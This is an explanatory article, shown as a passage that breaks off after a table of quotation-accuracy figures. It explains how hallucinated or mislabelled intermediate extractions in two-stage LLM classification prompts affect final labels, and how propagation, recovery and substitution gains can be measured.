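# How hallucinated intermediate outputs affect final classifications in multi-step LLM prompting

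## Two-stage prompts and the errors they can make

A large language model is a program that takes a text, the prompt, and continues it one word or word fragment at a time. Many people use these models to classify documents. The prompt contains a document and a fixed set of labels, and the model replies with one of the labels. With a two-stage prompt, the model first produces intermediate information about the document, often a list of relevant passages, and then uses that information to choose the label. The two steps can take place in one response or in separate calls to the model.

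Two-stage prompts are often used on clinical text. In *Mobility Functional Status Ascertainment in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues (2025) tried to identify patients who had trouble moving about from their clinical notes. In one of their set-ups, the model first decides whether a section of a note mentions a given kind of mobility, such as walking, and then whether the patient is impaired in it. Google Cloud's advice page for developers, *Break down complex tasks into simpler prompts*, gives a commercial example in which one prompt extracts the complaints from a telephone company's customer feedback and a second sorts them into categories such as pricing and service reliability.

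An intermediate output is whatever the first stage passes to the second. It can be as simple as a yes or no for each kind of mobility, or much more detailed. For each indicator of self-harm, the model in *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) returns a quotation from the note, free-text reasoning and a label.

### Why people split the task

One reason to split a prompt is that each subtask is easier than the whole task. Google Cloud recommends smaller prompts for controllability, debugging and accuracy, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to tell developers that each subtask in a chain would get the model's full attention. Only experiments can show whether splitting a task improves accuracy.

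Another reason is that people can inspect the evidence. When the label "diabetes: yes" comes with a quoted passage, a reviewer has something to check it against. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a cancer-treatment system that records the key facts of a case, computes the stage of the disease by rule, selects a treatment scenario and writes a plan. When the plan differs from the clinician's, a reader can trace the difference to the facts, the stage, the scenario or the wording. This reason has held up better than the claim that each step gets the model's full attention. Anthropic's current *Prompting best practices* says that Claude now handles most multistep reasoning internally, but that separate calls are still useful for inspecting intermediate outputs or enforcing a fixed order of steps.

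Liu and colleagues cut their notes into sections partly because a whole note might be too long for the model to take in at once. An extraction stage can similarly shorten the input to the second stage. The question-answering system in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) labels every sentence of a clinical note as essential, supplementary or not relevant, and then composes its answer from the essential sentences. However, if the first stage wrongly discards a sentence, the second stage cannot use it.

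### Spans, labels and gold annotations

A span is a continuous stretch of the input text, such as a word or phrase. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) represents a labelled span as a triple (b, e, c), where b is the position of its first character, e is the position just after its last, and c is its category. In the sentence "Father had diabetes.", the span "diabetes" begins at character 12 and ends just before character 20, so if its category is "condition", the triple is (12, 20, condition). *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) adds an optional fourth element, the reason for the annotation. Extraction here means finding the relevant spans and giving each one a category. Because a category is also a label, "final label" will always mean the label for the whole document.

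*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes single-label annotation, where only the chosen label counts as data, from extractive annotation, where the extracted text is itself the measurement. A two-stage prompt chains the two, and according to the paper, such a pipeline is subject to the instability of both.

A language model doing extraction writes its answer as new text, so it can return words that are not in the input. Older taggers cannot do this because they attach a category to each word of the input. Semin and colleagues point out that a language model has no explicit mechanism for referring to a part of its input. Developers get around this by having the model copy out the whole text with tags around the spans, give numerical positions, or write out the words of each span so that a program can search for them in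 the source. The search fails if the model has changed the text while copying, for example by correcting a typo, and it is ambiguous if the same words occur twice.

An evaluator needs something to compare an extraction with before calling it wrong. An external annotation is intermediate information that comes from a person, another model or a rule rather than from the model under test. A gold annotation is an external annotation that the evaluator treats as correct. For *ConstructCIE* (2026), by Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, two construction-safety experts independently marked the causes of accidents in 530 official reports, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

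Gold annotations also depend on the chosen annotation rules. Under the guidelines of Liu and colleagues, "right hand pain, hand swelling" does not count as difficulty in handling objects, because the note doesn't explicitly state that difficulty. A model that infers it is wrong by the gold annotation, though a clinician might well infer it too.

### Four errors in a two-sentence note

A two-stage prompt might process a clinical note that reads, in full, "Patient denies chest pain. Father had diabetes." To report the patient's conditions, stage one marks every condition in the note and labels it as present in the patient, absent, or belonging to someone else. Stage two must determine whether the patient has diabetes.

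The three labels are a shortened version of a standard set. The benchmark *BRIDGE* (2025) includes a task with six: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, and not associated with the patient. Clinicians ordinarily write "denies" when a patient reports not having a symptom, and *ClinicalBench* (2026) lists the word among the phrases that signal an absent condition. The correct extraction is therefore "chest pain: absent; diabetes: someone else". The correct final label is "no", meaning that the note records no diabetes in the patient.

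| First-stage error | What stage one returns | Final label if stage two follows the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | chest pain: absent; diabetes: someone else | No (right) |
| Invented span | the correct list plus "hypertension: present" | No (right) |
| Mislabelled span | chest pain: absent; diabetes: present | Yes (wrong) |
| Omitted span | chest pain: absent | No (right) |
| Boundary error | pain: absent; diabetes: someone else | No (right) |

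An invented span is one the model reports that does not occur in the input. A mislabelled span occurs in the input but has the wrong category. An omitted span is a relevant one that the first stage fails to report. A boundary error is a correct span with too many or too few words. Only the mislabelled span changes the answer here, because it attributes the father's disease to the patient, and the patient's disease is what stage two has to decide about.

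Like mislabelling, invention and omission can change the final answer, depending on the note and the question. If the model had invented "high blood sugar: present" instead of hypertension, stage two could reasonably have answered "yes". If the note had said "Patient has diabetes", omitting that span would have turned a correct "yes" into a "no". With the actual note, omission is harmless only because an empty list and a correct list lead to the same answer.

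Boundary errors become serious when the first stage returns only quotations, without labels. The quotation "Father had diabetes" shows that the condition is the father's, but "diabetes" alone doesn't show whose it is. *ContextD* describes an older rule-based method, ConText, which searches the words around a condition for trigger phrases that show whether the condition is negated, when it occurred and who has it. If ConText finds no trigger, it treats the condition as recent, not negated and the patient's own. A second stage that receives only the word "diabetes" would tend to do the same, because it has little information to suggest otherwise.

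The table also assumes that stage two only looks up diabetes in the list, as a fixed rule would. If stage two is a language model, an invented "hypertension: present" could influence its answer because hypertension and diabetes often occur together, even though that entry has no bearing on the question.

Researchers who classify extraction errors use much the same types under other names. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) use "hallucinated" only for spans that do not appear in the input. They divide boundary errors into spans that contain the gold span ("denies chest pain" for "chest pain"), spans that lie inside it ("pain") and spans that partly overlap it ("denies chest"). *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* (2024) calls invented spans "unmentioned spans" and omitted ones "missing spans".

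Nguyen and colleagues use the term "mis-extraction" for a case outside the four types, where the span is in the text but matches nothing the annotators marked. Marking "Patient" as a condition would be an example. People often use "hallucination" for all of these errors, so a reader comparing error rates should check which meaning each study uses.

Even the narrow meaning depends on the test used. Nguyen and colleagues count a span as hallucinated if they cannot match it to any part of the report, with some allowance for capitals and formatting. If the report had "diabetis" and the model returned "diabetes", such a test could count the span as invented, although the model had only corrected the spelling of a word in the report.

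### What the second stage receives

Developers arrange the two stages in three ways, which differ in what input the model has when it chooses the final label.

The simplest arrangement puts both stages in one response. Anthropic recommends this for long documents. In its medical example, the model copies relevant quotations from the patient's records and then lists the information that would help a diagnosis. In a training prompt from *From Documents to Spans* (2026), the model likewise lists the evidence in a clinical note and then the matching diagnostic codes. When it writes the codes, it still has the whole note available, along with the evidence it has just listed, which may be wrong.

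A developer can instead make two calls and include the source text in both. The second-stage prompt in *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) contains the document and one extracted condition, and the model decides whether that condition is present, absent, associated with someone else, and so on. The self-harm system also uses the original note in its last step, but that step is a trained classifier, not a prompt.

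In the third arrangement, the second call receives only the extraction. In Google Cloud's telephone-company example, for instance, the classifying prompt receives just the previous response. *From Documents to Spans* also has a training prompt of this kind, which supplies the evidence without the note.

These choices matter for recovery, when the final label is right although the intermediate output is wrong. Recovery can be trivial, as with the invented hypertension, which the answer never depended on. It can also be a real correction, in which the second stage departs from a misleading list. If the second stage receives the note along with "diabetes: present", the model can use the line "Father had diabetes" to answer "no". With the list alone, the prompt contains nothing about the father, so the model can only answer "no" by luck or by ignoring its only evidence.

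A partial exception is a list that contradicts itself. If stage one returns the whole phrase "Father had diabetes" under the label "present", the second stage could use the word "Father" to recognize that the diabetes is not the patient's. A span with too many words counts as an error, but it can protect the final label in this way.

A later stage that has access to the note can correct an earlier error, but it won't necessarily do so. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) divide a later stage's response into two decisions: whether to keep the answer it received and, if not, what to replace it with. A wrong answer can therefore be kept, replaced with the right one, or replaced with a different wrong one. They developed this scheme for debates between models and for models that review their own answers, where every stage answers the same question, so it applies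 only loosely to extraction. In the diabetes example, one wrong answer can't replace another because a "yes" can only change to a "no", but this can happen when there are dozens of diagnostic codes. They also caution that a changed answer does not prove that the model detected a mistake, since answers sometimes change because of chance or formatting.

### Wrong together, or wrong because

When an evaluator finds both a wrong extraction and a wrong final label for the same note, the extraction error is sometimes the cause of the wrong label. For example, if the second call received only "diabetes: present" and answered "yes", the false entry is the obvious explanation.

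A false intermediate output may not be the cause of the wrong answer that follows it. Stage one might label the father's diabetes correctly but invent hypertension, and stage two, which also receives the note, might misread the second sentence and answer "yes". Both outputs are wrong, but the hypertension may have had nothing to do with the answer. Or, in a single response, the model might take "Father had diabetes" to be about the patient. That misreading produces both the false entry and the false answer, and correcting the entry might not change the answer. Hard or oddly worded notes will tend to produce such pairs of errors.

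Some newer models reason before they write the single response. Anthropic's documentation lists several Claude models on which this reasoning, called thinking, is always on. Such a model could reach "yes" before it writes the first span, and the printed list would then be closer to a justification for the answer than a cause of it.

Human annotators face this problem when they trace a failure to its origin. In the benchmark *AgentHallu* (2026), which concerns AI agents that work through many steps, annotators hold a step responsible if it introduces a factual error that directly distorts the outcome or if it passes on an error from an earlier step. Both criteria require annotators to judge whether an error influenced what came later, and two wrong outputs alone do not establish that.

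A first-stage error propagates, in the strict sense, when the final label is wrong but would have been right with a correct extraction. To estimate what the second stage would have answered, one can replace "diabetes: present" with a clinician's "diabetes: someone else" and run the second stage again on the same note, leaving everything else unchanged. If the answer changes from "yes" to "no", the false entry caused the wrong label, unless the change came from random variation between runs. If the answer stays "yes", the second stage would have failed on that note anyway. Counting the changes over many notes gives a propagation rate.

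## How an early error reaches the final label, and how to measure it

A language model can return different outputs for the same prompt, so a formal account treats each stage as a probability distribution over possible outputs. Camuffo and colleagues describe an annotation pipeline as a chain of such distributions. Each stage receives its instructions, the source text and the outputs of the earlier stages it builds on. The probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities of its stages. For a source text x, an extraction z and a final label y, the two-stage version is:

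P(z, y | x) = P₁(z | x) · P₂(y | x, z)

The bar means "given". P₁ is the chance that the first stage returns z for this text, and P₂ is the chance that the second stage returns y. If the second call receives only the extraction, P₂(y | x, z) becomes P₂(y | z), and the text can influence the label only through z.

The worked example of Camuffo and colleagues has more stages. It classifies companies by whether they are "ambidextrous", meaning that they both explore new business and exploit their existing business. A model quotes passages about each activity, a later stage scores the activities from those quotations, and a fixed rule turns the scores into a label. An invented quotation can therefore distort a score, which can make the label wrong.

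Adding up over all possible extractions gives the chance of a wrong label. The sum becomes manageable if one sorts extractions into wrong and right ones and averages over all texts:

overall error = p · a + (1 − p) · b

Here p is the share of texts with a wrong extraction, a is the final error rate on those texts, and b is the final error rate on texts with a correct extraction. The recovery rate, 1 − a, is the share of texts with a wrong extraction that still get the correct final label. The risk difference is a − b. Both measures average over harmless errors, such as the invented "hypertension", and decisive ones, such as the mislabelled "diabetes".

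The equation can also be written as b + p · (a − b). If the two groups of texts differed only in their extractions, perfect extraction would lower the error to b and raise accuracy by p · (a − b). The substitution gain, which is final accuracy with gold annotations minus final accuracy with the model's own extractions, shows whether that happens.

### A thousand texts

Suppose a pipeline processes 1,000 texts. The first stage extracts the wrong information from 300 of them, and the second stage misclassifies 90 of those 300 and 70 of the other 700. So p is 0.30, a is 90/300 = 0.30, and b is 70/700 = 0.10. The overall error rate is 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.16, and accuracy is 84%.

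The final label is right on 84% of the texts. The first stage is right on 70% of the texts and the second on 90% of those, so both stages are right on 0.70 × 0.90 = 63%. Using that figure to predict accuracy gives a result 21 points too low, because it leaves out the 210 texts that received the right label after a wrong extraction. The recovery rate, which is the share of texts with a wrong extraction that still received the right label, is 210/300, or 70%.

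Multiplying the accuracies of the steps gives a worst case for final accuracy, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* If each of N steps, after a correct start, goes wrong with probability at most α, the chance that every step is right is at least (1 − α)^N, leaving aside the checks and retries that their theorem also covers. Final accuracy can fall to that bound if errors are irreversible, but it can be higher if a later step can repair an earlier one.

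*CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, provides real values for p, a and b. Language models sorted reviewers' comments into categories for the benchmark and later judged who was right when a reviewer and a paper's authors disagreed. The first step was faulty for 11% of the material, measured by word count. The later judgment was wrong for 47.5% of that material and 31.4% of the rest. The formula gives an overall error of 33.2%, so a perfect first step would lower the error by at most 1.8 percentage points, even if the faulty first step caused the whole difference between the two rates.

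The benchmark's developers also report that material with a faulty first step contains 15.7% of all the wrong judgments. Most of those judgments would have been wrong anyway at the ordinary error rate of 31.4%, so the faulty step can explain only the excess, which is about 5% of all errors. Some of that excess may instead be due to harder papers. The judgments were entirely right for 48% of the papers and entirely wrong for 18%, and the developers conclude that some papers are harder than others.

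### What gold annotations change

In the 1,000-text example, the risk difference of 20 points suggests that perfect extraction would cut the errors on the 300 badly extracted texts from 90 to 30, leaving 100 errors overall. An evaluator can test this by rerunning the second stage with gold annotations. Suppose the gold annotations fix 40 wrong labels but make 10 correct ones wrong, leaving 130 errors. Accuracy then rises from 84% to 87%, a substitution gain of 3 points rather than the 6 that the risk difference suggested.

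| Model's extraction | Label with the model's extraction | Label with the gold annotation | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 200 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Right | Right | Right | 630 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 70 |

The table is based on the assumptions that a correct extraction is identical to the gold annotation and that the second stage always gives the same answer to the same input. Replacing the extraction with the gold annotation therefore can't change the answer on the 700 texts with correct extractions.

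Only the 40 texts in the top row show propagation in the strict sense. They make up 13% of the 300 wrong extractions, or 44% of the 90 cases in which both outputs were wrong, so anyone reporting a "propagation rate" should specify the denominator. In the other 50 of those 90 cases, the label would have been wrong even with a correct extraction. In 10 further cases the wrong extraction helped, which can happen when the first stage omits a passage that the second stage would have misread.

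With gold annotations, the 300 texts still produce 60 errors. That is a rate of 20%, twice the rate on the other 700, although the extractions are now right everywhere. If g stands for this 20%, the risk difference splits into two parts:

a − b = (a − g) + (g − b)

0.30 − 0.10 = (0.30 − 0.20) + (0.20 − 0.10)

Half of the apparent effect, a − g, is the causal effect of the wrong extractions on the texts where they occurred. Multiplied by p, it gives the substitution gain of 3 points. The other half, g − b, exists because the model tends to extract badly from texts that it would misclassify even with perfect annotations.

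### Why hard texts mislead

Hard texts can produce exactly these numbers. Suppose 320 of the 1,000 texts are hard, perhaps because they are long or full of abbreviations.

| Texts | Extraction | Number | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Right | 560 | 28 | 5% |
| Easy | Wrong | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| Hard | Right | 140 | 42 | 30% |
| Hard | Wrong | 180 | 72 | 40% |

A wrong extraction raises the error rate by 10 percentage points for both easy and hard texts. The pooled difference is 20 points, however, because hard texts make up 60% of the texts with wrong extractions and only 20% of those with correct ones. This is confounding. Difficulty contributes to both wrong extractions and wrong labels, so the two occur together more often than the effect of extraction on the label would explain.

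*Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) derives the same bias for mathematics problems. A hard problem makes a model less likely both to use a helpful concept and to answer correctly, so the observed association overstates how much the concept helps. When the experimenter decides whether the model uses the concept, difficulty no longer influences that choice and the bias disappears. Gold substitution removes the bias in the same way.

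An evaluator who knows how difficult each text is can skip the experiment and compare only texts of equal difficulty. In the table above, this gives the right answer of 10 points, but the difficulty of real texts is harder to observe. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) edited the dependencies in arithmetic problems and recorded whether models changed their answers appropriately. With the model GLM-5.3, the success rate was 7.4 points higher among problems it had originally answered correctly than among all problems. Pan and Pan suspected that difficulty explained this gap, and used the number of operations in a problem to measure it. Differences in that number accounted for 42.8% of the gap with GLM-5.3, and for as little as 21.9% with other models. If a simple count leaves most of the gap unexplained in artificial arithmetic,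 adjusting for the length of a clinical note is unlikely to remove all the confounding.

Confounding also affects predictions made by multiplying the accuracies of separately tested stages. In the example, the second stage is 87% accurate when it receives gold annotations for every text. Multiplying by the first stage's 70% gives 61%, but both stages are right on 63% of the texts because their errors fall on the same texts more often than they would by chance. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) warns that this product can be too high or too low when errors are correlated, and treats it as a rough intuition about compounding risk.

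### Counting fixed and newly broken labels

The substitution gain of 3 points is the net result of 40 improvements and 10 losses. The same gain could come from 80 improvements and 50 losses. In that case, wrong extractions would have caused 80 errors, and gold annotations would have made 50 correct labels wrong, perhaps because the annotators' categories did not match the ones the second-stage prompt was written for. The developer should work on extraction in the first case, but in the second should find out why correct annotations do so much harm.

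*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for comparing two methods on the same cases:

change in accuracy = (fixed − newly broken) / number of cases

The paper pairs this with McNemar's test, a standard test for before-and-after comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes. The test counts only the cases where one method is right and the other is wrong. If the substitution made no difference on average, each changed label would be as likely to be fixed as broken, like the toss of a fair coin. The test calculates how often 50 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 10, which is about 2 times in 100,000. For a split of 80 to 50, it is about 1 in 100, although the gain is again 30 texts.

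Pairing also saves texts. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (c − d²) / d²

Here c is the share of cases whose outcome changes in either direction. Kotawala writes the middle term as the variance of the paired differences, which is the same quantity for yes-or-no outcomes. With c = 0.05 and d = 0.03, about 430 texts are enough. If the evaluator tested the two versions on separate sets of texts, each set would need about 2,160. The reduction was smaller in Kotawala's comparisons between models on public leaderboards, with a median factor of 2.15, as one would expect because different models disagree on more answers.

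When few labels change, calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is safer than using the common approximation. Kotawala found a pair of models whose difference was significant at the 5% level under the approximation (p = 0.049) but not under the exact test (p = 0.054). An evaluator who tries many models or prompts also needs to correct for the number of tests. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) does this when it counts the multiple-choice questions that each of several prompting methods fixes or breaks.

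McNemar's test would show no effect if gold annotations fixed 40 labels and broke 40 others, even though the extraction mattered for 80 texts. *Instability Floors* (2026), on fairness audits of clinical AI agents, makes this point about effects that cancel out. It adds that counting all changed answers is no substitute, because the total does not show the direction of the changes.

Such cancellation is common. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change, but its chance of answering a given question correctly moved by 4.3 points on average, up for some questions and down for others. The newer GPT-5.5's chance moved less, by 2.4 points on average, and its overall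 accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

Some labels would change even if the evaluator ran the second stage twice on the same extraction. Zhang and colleagues estimated this random variation by drawing repeatedly from answers to the unaltered questions, simulating an experiment with no real difference between conditions, and subtracted it from their results. A substitution study can do something similar by rerunning the second stage on the model's own extractions. If the rerun alone fixed 10 labels and broke 10, the 10 labels that broke under gold annotations would be no evidence that a wrong extraction had ever helped, and some of the 40 fixed labels would also be due to chance. The net gain of 30 would still stand as an estimate, because random changes go both ways equally often and so mostly cancel when the broken labels are subtracted from the fixed ones.

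### When errors shrink and when they grow

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), on systems of several cooperating models, offers a general measure of whether a stage dampens or amplifies errors. The experimenter alters a stage's input and divides the resulting change in the output by the change in the input:

ratio = distance between the two outputs / distance between the two inputs

The distance between two texts is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct sentences that appear in both. If one sentence out of ten changes in the input and three out of ten change in the output, the distances are 1 − 9/11 = 0.18 and 1 − 7/13 = 0.46. The ratio of output distance to input distance is about 2.5, so the error grows.

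The paper's distance measure needs adapting for classification because it discards strings of ten characters or fewer, so it would not register a change from "yes" to "no". One can instead count a changed label as 1 and an unchanged label as 0. A small extraction error then scores either 0 or 1, so only the average over many texts is informative.

An early error is least likely to change the final label when the label does not depend on the affected span. A language model in the second stage may still react to that span, since even meaningless words changed some answers in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. But they used thousands of tokens, and the effect tended to grow with length, so a single erroneous span should usually have a much smaller effect.

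Redundant evidence also makes a wrong label less likely. If a note mentions the patient's diabetes in three places, any one of which is enough for the correct label, and the first stage misses each mention 20% of the time, it misses all three only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, which they are not if all three mentions use the abbreviation "T2DM" and the model does not recognize it.

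Redundancy helps less against false positives. Suppose the second stage answers "yes" if any extracted span points to diabetes, and each of three irrelevant passages has a 2% chance of producing such a span by mistake. The chance of at least one false span is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. Requiring several agreeing spans would make a false span less likely to change the label, but would make a missed span more likely to do so.

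If the source text is still visible, the second stage can bypass a bad extraction. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) studied this with tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate output into the decision, such as adding up the points on a marking checklist, so they knew which grade should follow when they edited the checklist. Models often kept an answer that no longer matched. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases in which the answer matched the intermediate output both before and after the edit was, on average, 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share in which it matched before the edit. When the model passed the intermediate output to a program that applied the rule, the gap shrank to less than 3 percentage points in most settings.

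With a program of this kind, errors in the extraction affect the label as much as corrections do. A model that can recover from a bad extraction can also disregard a clinician's correction. If the second stage had to follow the extraction and every wrong extraction implied a wrong label, *a* would equal 1, there would be no recovery, and accuracy in the 1,000-text example would fall to the 63% of the "both stages must be right" rule. Withholding the source text pushes a pipeline in that direction. In longer pipelines, each rewriting can remove more of the information needed to catch an error. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes this with a Markov model, in which an error's chance of surviving the next stage depends only on its present state.

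### What each research design can establish

Researchers study propagation by observing which errors occur together, by substituting correct annotations, or by inserting errors on purpose.

| Design | Comparison | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Texts with wrong extractions against texts with right ones | The recovery rate and the risk difference | How much of the difference comes from hard texts |
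| Substitution | The same texts with the model's extractions and with gold annotations | How much accuracy the model's actual extraction errors cost | Whether the correctness of the annotations caused the gain |
| Error insertion | The same texts with a right extraction and with a corrupted one | Whether a particular error can change the label | How often the model makes that error by itself |

Measuring association takes the least work, because someone only has to mark both outputs as right or wrong. It is enough to show that recovery happens and how often. It cannot show how much the final labels would improve with better extraction, and in the example, an estimate based on it would have been twice the real improvement.

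The most direct way to measure the effect of an early error is to correct it and rerun the later steps, but an improvement does not prove that the correct content was responsible. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took long answers that contained a wrong fact and further claims built on it. They replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, with 50 answers improving and 3 getting worse. Substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well. The models almost never knew the correct answers to these obscure questions, so the experiment is not a close match for classifying a document that contains its own evidence. The same control is still useful there. An evaluator could replace wrong extractions with other wrong extractions, and credit the gold annotations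 only with the improvement beyond that.

Gold annotations can also differ from a correct extraction in style, length or detail. If the annotators knew the final diagnosis when they marked the spans, their selection may reveal it and inflate the measured gain. The evaluator also has to keep the stages in their usual arrangement. If a model normally extracts and classifies in one response, the evaluator should insert the new extraction into that response and let the model continue. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used this method for inserted errors because a model asked for the answer in a separate turn can work it out again from the question.

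The effect of an inserted error is the final error rate with the error minus the rate without it. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) calls the equivalent quantity for conversations with a memory the total propagation effect. The experimenter chooses where the error goes, so difficulty cannot confound the comparison, but it can still limit how far the result applies. Jia and Mu inserted errors only into reasoning that had led to a correct answer, and the share of wrong answers afterwards was 3.9% on school mathematics, 22.3% on a knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kinds of inserted error differed between the mathematics and the other two sets, but the same kinds did more damage on the hard reasoning tasks than on the knowledge test. Texts that a pipeline already handles correctly are mostly easy. In the 1,000-text example, 84% of the 630 texts with two right outputs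 are easy, against 40% of the texts with wrong extractions. Errors inserted into the 630 might therefore do less damage than the model's own errors elsewhere.

Pan and Pan describe the general form of this problem. If A records whether a case responds to the intervention and C whether the model originally answered it correctly, then restricting a study to correct answers shifts the measured response rate by:

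shift = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when correctly answered cases respond more often than others and negative when they respond less often. Pan and Pan's shift was positive, while the results of Jia and Mu suggest a negative one for propagation, probably because the two studies measured different outcomes. Pan and Pan required the model to work out a new correct answer after the edit, which is easier on easy problems, whereas Jia and Mu counted the answers that went wrong.

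Substitution and insertion can also give different results for the same pipeline. Somov and colleagues found that models followed an edit more often when it corrupted a right intermediate output than when it corrected a wrong one. Difficulty may again explain part of this asymmetry, because a correction is only possible where the model has already made a mistake. Even if inserted errors damage many labels, gold annotations may not bring an equally large gain. The gain also depends on how often the errors occur naturally. If an inserted error overturns 20% of labels but the first stage makes that error in only 5% of texts, it would account for about one wrong label in a hundred texts, provided it did the same damage where it occurs naturally.

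## How often the extracted spans are wrong

Gold annotations can only improve the final label where the model's extraction was wrong, so the gain from substituting them cannot exceed the share of texts with a wrong extraction. Most studies report errors per span, but a text with several spans is more likely to contain an error. If 5% of spans are wrong and the errors are independent, 23% of texts with five spans contain at least one wrong span. Real errors probably cluster in difficult texts, which would lower this figure.

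### Testing and scoring a span

Invented spans are the easiest error to measure because the test needs no gold annotation. In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) remove punctuation from the span and the source text, lowercase both, and look for an exact match. Their hallucination rate is the share of the model's spans without a match.

The test rejects faithful paraphrases as well as corrected typos, although a faithful paraphrase gives the second stage the same information as the original wording. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers to veterinary questions, used a language model to sort the quotations that did not match their source. Most differed only in formatting or were faithful paraphrases.

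The test also lets some harmful spans through. It ignores categories, so "diabetes: present" passes even when only the father has diabetes. Normalising can also hide an error, because removing the decimal point turns "1.5 mg" into "15 mg".

Some "hallucination" rates are not based on this test. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), for example, uses "hallucinated" for any false positive, including real words that the annotators left unmarked.

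To measure the other errors, an evaluator has to compare the extraction with gold annotations. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the boundaries and the category both agree. "Denies chest pain" then scores zero against the gold span "chest pain", just as "hypertension" would. Overlap scoring gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the predicted words that belong to the gold span, recall is the share of the gold words that the prediction contains, and F1 combines them:

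F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Sampath and colleagues pair each predicted span with at most one gold span, add up the F1 scores of the pairs, and divide by the number of predicted or gold spans, whichever is larger. They chose this over exact matching because people disagree about where an emotional phrase begins and ends. Suppose the gold spans are "chest pain" and "diabetes", and the model returns "denies chest pain", "diabetes" and "hypertension". For "denies chest pain", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8. The overall score is (0.8 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.6.

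Some studies report two versions of F1. Hard F1 counts an overlap only if the category is also right, while soft F1 ignores the category, so the gap between them shows how much mislabelling lowers the score. Neither version measures how much an error affects the second stage. If the gold span is "Father had diabetes", the prediction "diabetes" still scores 0.5, although it leaves out whose diabetes it is.

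### Invented spans

The models in SEER read transcripts of real speech and pick out the phrases that express emotion. With the "retrieve" prompt, a model lists the phrases, while with the "highlight" prompt, it copies the whole passage and puts markers around those phrases.

Sampath and colleagues tested 14 open models, and three small ones had the highest hallucination rates when retrieving phrases from single sentences: 16.3% for Phi-4-mini, 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.3% for Llama 3.2 3B. Inability to copy text does not fully explain these errors, because when asked to reproduce passages of plain, neutral sentences, Llama 3.1 8B did so perfectly 100% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B 99% of the time. Phi-4-mini's rate was only 71%.

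With the highlight prompt, the rates were 5% or less. However, Sampath and colleagues used this prompt only on models with at least 14 billion parameters, because smaller ones had done badly in a preliminary test, so the lower rates may be due to model size rather than the prompt. On single sentences, F1 was typically 0.15 to 0.2 lower with the highlight prompt than with the retrieve prompt.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering had little effect on the hallucination rate but a much larger effect on which phrases they chose. With the retrieve prompt on single sentences, Qwen 3 1.7B's F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.31, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.43 to 0.53.

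Newer open models still make copying errors. Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, used six datasets, with tasks from finding names in news reports to answering legal questions. One of their prompts asks for each span together with a short piece of the surrounding text, so that a program can locate it. The program could not find the copied text in the input for 8.5% of the spans overall and 22.4% of those from the legal passages, which were fairly long. It required an exact match, so small copying slips counted as failures. Software that forced the models to produce correctly formatted lists did not help, because it controls the form of the output, not the wording of the quotations.

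When the same kinds of model had to copy the whole input and add tags, the copied text differed from the input in 34.6% of outputs. This figure is not comparable with the 8.5%, because even one changed character in a long essay counts as a difference.

Štulc and Drchal then prevented the model from inventing text by allowing it to produce, at each step, only the next piece of the input or a valid tag. Every output reproduced its input exactly, except in a tiny share of runs that never finished. The method requires control over how the model chooses each token, so it does not work through a service that returns only finished text.

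The strongest models from 2026 hardly need such a constraint to quote accurately. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, supporting each claim with a word-for-word quotation. The table gives the share of quotations that failed to match the source in their study and in *VetScore*. The looser test allows for ellipses and, in the guideline study, small formatting differences.

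| Model | Source of the quotations | Fail exact test | Fail looser test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medical guidelines | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Medical guidelines | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Medical guidelines | 5.7% | 2.6% |
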